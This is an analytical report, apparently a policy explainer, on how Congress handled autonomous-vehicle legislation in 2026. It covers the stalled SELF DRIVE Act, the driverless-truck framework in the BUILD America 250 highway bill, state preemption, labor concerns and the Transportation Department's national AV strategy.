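Tesla's jobs forecast is weak evidence about AVs, because a factory needs workers whether or not its cars drive themselves. Waymo's jobs are easier to attribute to the technology, since somebody has to clean, charge and repair the fleet. But its 400,000 weekly trips would occupy 5,000 full-time drivers giving 80 rides each. Some of those trips would not have happened without Waymo, so it would displace fewer drivers than that. Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes only about 300 full-time workers, half of them abroad.

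Moreno said that Waymo charges almost exactly what Uber does and that its business model is to eliminate the cost of the driver. He also attacked Waymo's plan to use vehicles from a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Peters asked how Congress could steer AV companies toward American factories and union labor. Peña answered that Waymo installs its driving system in Arizona and that a steady supply of vehicles helps it stay ahead of China.

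The unions' demand for an operator on board is reasonable for a city bus, where the driver also deals with fights, medical emergencies and passengers who need help. If Congress also applied it to robotaxis, it would end driverless service. TTD's Regan called the current piecemeal rules untenable and asked for a federal framework with minimum safety standards.

Cantwell believes trucking worries the unions most. When John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked about truckers, Farrah predicted that anyone who drives a truck today will be able to retire as a truck driver, though no company offered to guarantee this. He expects human-driven and automated trucks to share the work.

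Smith admitted he had no good answers on jobs. He thinks the industry has so far created far more jobs than it has eliminated, but that nobody knows whether this will last. He supports an early-warning system in which companies, unions and governments share current employment data. Congress could require AV companies to report how many people they employ, where and in what work, which would at least provide actual counts instead of forecasts.

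## What Congress did with the proposals

By early December 2026, ten months after the hearing, Congress had enacted no national rules for self-driving cars or trucks. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 won its House subcommittee vote by 12 to 11 but apparently did not reach a full committee vote, the usual next step. A framework for driverless trucks, part of the House's highway bill, won a full committee vote by 62 to 2, but the whole House had not voted on it.

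| Measure | Subject | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) | Vehicles with an ADS | House subcommittee, 12–11, 10 February |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) | General vehicle safety | House committee, 48–1, 21 May |
| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) | Highway reauthorization, with a framework for driverless trucks | House committee, 62–2, 22 May |
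| AMERICA DRIVES Act (H.R. 4661) | Driverless trucks | Introduced |
| Senate AV title | Cars and trucks | Planned, with no known text |
| Connected Vehicle Security Act (S. 4429) | Vehicle technology from China and other countries | Senate committee, voice vote, 22 July |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | AVs at emergency scenes | Introduced |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (H.R. 6500) | Stopgap for existing programs | Enacted in September |

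*Progress of the main 2026 measures by early December.*

### Cars stall in the House

Latta and Dingell had introduced similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021. On 13 January 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on their latest draft. Smart Cities Dive reports that Dingell said there that they had made "very significant progress" but some groups were still concerned. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the draft "incredibly important" but wanted more data on unexpected stops and how they affect emergency crews. She had in mind the previous month's power cut in San Francisco.

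Latta introduced the bill on 5 February with Dingell as a cosponsor. Five days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's commerce subcommittee considered it along with 11 other bills, according to the committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). (A markup is a session in which members amend bills and vote on them.) Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, but the subcommittee passed the bill 12 to 11. Opponents worried about preemption of state law and thought the bill required too little data from companies.

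Dingell's vote did not change the result, but it left the bill without bipartisan sponsorship. She said the same day that she believed a bipartisan framework would become law, which suggests that she objected to the bill's text rather than to any federal law. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, said it would take time to get the issue right. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, agreed that the bill needed more time. He also mentioned the 30 September deadline for the highway bill, which may explain why the subcommittee voted on a bill he considered unfinished.

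The full House Committee on Energy and Commerce voted on 16 bills on 21 May. Its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026) lists the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which passed 48 to 1, but not the SELF DRIVE Act.

*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the modernization act contains no major AV provisions. In February, committee staff had described reforms to NHTSA's exemptions as part of the bill. Either the committee had removed them by May or the lawyers did not count them as major. One supporter, Gabe Evans of Colorado, praised the bill's other provisions, on tires, flammability studies and street safety.

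As of 17 June, the committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act. Its leaders said they would keep working to add the act to the final highway package. No later vote on the act was known as of early December.

### What the truck framework would allow and require

House Republicans and Democrats did agree on trucks. In May the two leaders of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, Republican Sam Graves of Missouri and Democrat Rick Larsen of Washington, introduced the BUILD America 250 Act. The bill would spend $580 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2031, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). One subtitle would create the first federal framework for commercial vehicles that have an ADS and cross state lines. The Transportation Committee could write that subtitle because it oversees truck and bus operations, which FMCSA regulates.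 The House Energy and Commerce Committee oversees vehicle design, which NHTSA regulates.

Suppose a company wants to send a Level 4 truck full of furniture from Dallas to Los Angeles with nobody in the cab. The framework would not require a person on board, but it would set other conditions. Cannon (2026), in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, and Peters and colleagues describe the main ones:

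1. The manufacturer must give the Transportation Secretary a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.
2. While the ADS is driving, the manufacturer has the duties of a driver. It keeps them if the truck fails to notice that it has left its ODD or fails to stop safely.
3. Remote staff who perform part of the driving must have the right license for a commercial vehicle and work in the United States. Time they spend monitoring the truck counts toward the federal limits on driving hours.
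4. If the truck breaks down, it may warn traffic with beacons on its cab. Existing rules expect a driver to climb out and set up warning triangles or similar devices.
5. Someone must report serious crashes, defined much as in the SELF DRIVE Act.

The framework would require a human operator on board if the truck were carrying gasoline instead of furniture, or if the vehicle were a school bus. A Level 3 truck would need a driver in the driver's seat regardless of its cargo.

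This bill requires a stronger safety case than the SELF DRIVE Act does. Truck manufacturers would have to submit their evidence to the government, while carmakers could keep theirs until NHTSA asked for it. The truck bill also uses the safety of a human-driven vehicle as its benchmark, while the SELF DRIVE Act requires only that the system pose no unreasonable risk. Because deaths are so rare per mile, truck developers would have to rely mainly on simulations, test tracks and less serious crashes to show that they meet the benchmark.

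Much of the framework would also depend on rules that do not exist yet. The department would have two years to write the safety standard. An 18-member committee from the industry, labor, the police and other groups would advise on inspections, data, training and the skills an ADS must have. The committee would also consider how many trucks one remote worker may oversee. Cannon reports that the department would have to set a cap on that number, while Peters and colleagues describe it as a subject for the committee's recommendations. A company running 500 trucks would need 100 remote workers on duty under a cap of five trucks each, but only ten under a cap of 50.

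### How the framework would meet state truck rules

The furniture truck would cross Texas, New Mexico, Arizona and California on its way from Dallas to Los Angeles. Texas would require written assurances, California would require staged permits, and any state on the route could stop the trip by requiring a driver in the cab. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and even litigation as autonomous trucks move from testing to deployment.

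The AMERICA DRIVES Act, an earlier House bill, would directly preempt state laws that require drivers in commercial vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026). BUILD America 250 has a similar aim, but Peters and colleagues write that it would instead clarify that existing federal preemption of state rules on commercial vehicle safety also covers vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). Much of its framework, including its safety case, resembles the SELF DRIVE Act.

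Under that existing law, states cannot enforce a truck safety rule that is weaker than the federal one. They can enforce a stricter rule unless the Transportation Department decides that it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or puts an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. In 2018 the department used this power to stop California from applying its meal and rest break rules to truckers covered by federal limits on driving hours.

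If the framework worked the same way, Texas could probably keep most of its assurances, because they add little to what a federal standard would require. California's testing requirements would be stricter than the federal rule, so they would remain in force until the department ruled against them. The department would be most likely to rule against a law requiring a driver in every truck, since it would prevent all driverless truck trips.

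Don Burnette, the head of the trucking company Kodiak AI, said the bill would replace the state patchwork with "a single federal standard". That probably overstates its effect, because the department would have to act against the stricter state rules and would need a federal rule to compare them with. A department that favored the industry might act quickly, but a later one might not act at all. This approach does have an advantage over the SELF DRIVE Act's preemption clause, because a federal official would have to look at each state rule and give reasons for overriding it.

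### Why trucks won votes and cars did not

The 62–2 vote exaggerates the support for driverless trucks. Members were voting on five years of money for roads, bridges and transit, so a member who disliked the truck subtitle had many other reasons to vote yes. The 12–11 vote was on AVs alone. Energy and Commerce members also voted almost unanimously for a vehicle safety bill after leaving the SELF DRIVE Act out of it. The truck framework might well have split the Transportation Committee too if members had voted on it separately.

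Still, the truck bill partly addresses both main objections to the car bill. It would make NHTSA's existing order on crash reports a formal requirement, whereas the SELF DRIVE Act as introduced would replace the order with something narrower. On preemption, it would extend a power the department already has over trucks. Long-distance trucks also need national rules more than robotaxis do.

The truck bill also offers more to workers. It would keep people on board for some loads, require remote drivers to work in the United States and pay to train truck drivers and mechanics for the new vehicles. The training grants would rise from $27.5 million to $29.5 million a year, for a total of about $142 million over five years if they rose evenly. That is roughly one dollar in every 4,000 the bill would spend. The sum is small next to the jobs at stake, so the staffing rules are probably the more valuable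 concession.

The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, wanted Congress to include trucks in its AV legislation because driverless trucks, which could take work from its members, were already running in Texas without federal conditions. At a Senate hearing in June, the union's Cole Scandaglia called for strong NHTSA standards before commercial AVs entered the market and for real oversight by the FMCSA, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *The Need for Speed*. The union won't get those standards or that oversight if Congress leaves trucks out.

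Not everyone on the safety side was satisfied. Wilson (2026) writes in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that the bill undermines truck safety standards and paves the way for "the rapid rollout of untested AVs". "Untested" is hard to reconcile with a safety case that must describe how the company tested its trucks. It makes more sense to worry that the department, which would have to judge the evidence, might do so badly.

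### Whether the House passed the truck bill

The full House did not pass the framework. The Holland & Knight alert describes the committee vote of 22 May, although its headline reads as if the House had passed the framework. The firm expected the full House to take up the bill in June or July. In mid-July Graves said that it would not reach the floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). In mid-November advocates were still urging the committee to abandon the bill, and Wilson describes it as having passed only the committee.

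The delay was mostly due to issues unrelated to AVs. The House tax committee, Ways and Means, still had to contribute to the bill. The Transportation Committee had also voted 54 to 11 to add a rail safety amendment over the objections of its chairman, Graves, who said it would raise costs for freight railroads and consumers. Because the truck framework was part of the highway bill, it had to wait for agreement on railroads, transit and fuel taxes.

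### The Senate's AV title

Cruz did not have a text, but at a subcommittee hearing on 9 June he said that his committee was "hard at work" on its part of the highway bill and that one important element, "I hope, will be an AV title". According to the Miami Herald's *Transportation safety technology drawing interest in Congress*, he had at first discussed limiting the title to cars but changed his mind after hearing that the Teamsters wanted trucks included. The Eno Center reported that he hoped to pass it by the end of the year.

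His committee could in principle write rules for cars and trucks together because it handles vehicle safety for both, whereas the House divides the work between two committees. Democrats on the committee were also interested. Ben Ray Luján, who survived a head-on collision with a drunk driver in the early 1990s, spoke at the June hearing about how AVs and other technology might prevent such crashes.

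A week later, Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia was less encouraging. She chairs the committee that writes the highway part of the bill and also sits on Cruz's committee. Asked about negotiations in the Commerce Committee, she told Roll Call, "I don't think we've started that yet." The two statements do not necessarily contradict each other, since Cruz's staff could have been drafting before negotiations began. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on Capito's committee, had seen "no signs of life" from the other three Senate committees involved. He had a partisan reason to blame the Republican majority, but he also pointed out that Republican leaders had not yet set a total for the bill, which the committees needed before they could divide up the money.

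No Senate text appears to have been published or voted on between then and early December. The vehicle bill that the committee approved on 22 July was the one on Chinese technology. Cantwell's view in February that AV rules might fit better in another bill was never tested, because there were no Senate rules to include in one.

### What happened when the old law expired

Congress extended the 2021 law before it lapsed. The Senate passed a stopgap, H.R. 6500, by 90 to 6 on 8 August, and the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September. The stopgap funded the government and kept surface transportation programs running until 11 December, just over ten weeks past the original deadline.

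Congress did not keep all of the money. The 2021 law had set aside some funding years in advance, and APTA calculates that without it, federal spending fell by 20% for public transit and 81% for passenger rail. *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* (Wood, 2026) puts the total shortfall at $36.8 billion a year. Congress left highway programs untouched, according to *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026).

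The extension removed the deadline that Cruz and the companies had counted on for AV legislation. A stopgap can carry small policy changes, and this one temporarily stopped the White House budget office from finishing a rule on federal grants. But lawmakers would risk a government shutdown by adding a disputed national framework to a stopgap.

At the end of November another extension seemed likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who expected one lasting until February or March. The White House suggested 31 March. On 2 December transit groups and their allies in Congress were still talking about an "upcoming" extension of the highway law and an "eventual" new law.

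### The midterms and the end of the session

The 119th Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left at the end of November. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quotes Politico's list of what lawmakers still hoped to finish, which includes defense, farming, permits and college sports but neither the highway bill nor AVs. A rushed deal was still possible in theory, but any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 expires at the end of this Congress. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and the subcommittee and committee votes of 2026 would have no formal effect.

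Democrats won the House in the November midterms. Larsen, who is likely to chair the Transportation Committee, told Politico that he and his colleagues would not be "starting from scratch" on the highway bill because they did not have the time. Because he introduced BUILD America 250 with Graves, its truck framework has a fairly good chance of returning in 2027. The group Transportation for America wants him to drop the whole bill, but its main objection is to the highway spending, and Congress could meet that objection without changing the truck provisions.

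The prospects for cars are harder to judge. Democrats on Energy and Commerce will have more influence over the next bill, and in February they complained about preemption and data. A new version would probably leave the states more power and require more reports from companies. That might win back Dingell's vote and with it a real chance of passing, but the bill would be less useful to carmakers that want one set of rules for the whole country. The Senate's 2018 bill also failed just after Democrats had won the House, and no AV law followed in the next Congress.

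### The Transportation Department's own strategy

On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put its Cybercab into service, the Transportation Department published a national strategy for automated vehicles. Its four objectives, according to the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, are to improve safety, make regulation more predictable, promote American companies and help AVs travel across state lines. The safety objective includes the first federal standards for how competently an automated vehicle drives.

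A strategy is not binding, but the department already has the power to do much of this. NHTSA can keep rewriting the standards that assume a human driver. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that the agency's head said he would "absolutely" consider ending the requirements that keep steering wheels in driverless cars. The FMCSA could also change the rule on warning triangles without waiting for BUILD America 250.

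The driving standards could matter most, because under the 1966 Act they would override any different state standards for the same skills. The department would get some of the preemption the industry wants, but only one skill at a time, and only after it had written a federal rule to replace the state ones. California could probably still require a permit and suspend it after a crash.

The department has much less power over the fourth objective. It plans to bring states and companies together to agree on corridors where AVs can cross state lines smoothly. Texas and New Mexico, for example, might agree to accept the same paperwork from a truck company. But the strategy would not let the department force a state to join. The department would also need Congress to raise the cap on exemptions, limit arbitration clauses or fund more staff. A later administration could repeal any rule the department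 finishes, though that would take a new rulemaking.

If NHTSA keeps to its timetable, it could finish federal driving standards by January 2029, perhaps before Congress passes a framework. The companies would then need less from Congress on vehicle design, but they would still need its help against state permits and suspensions, the issue on which the House bill ran into trouble.
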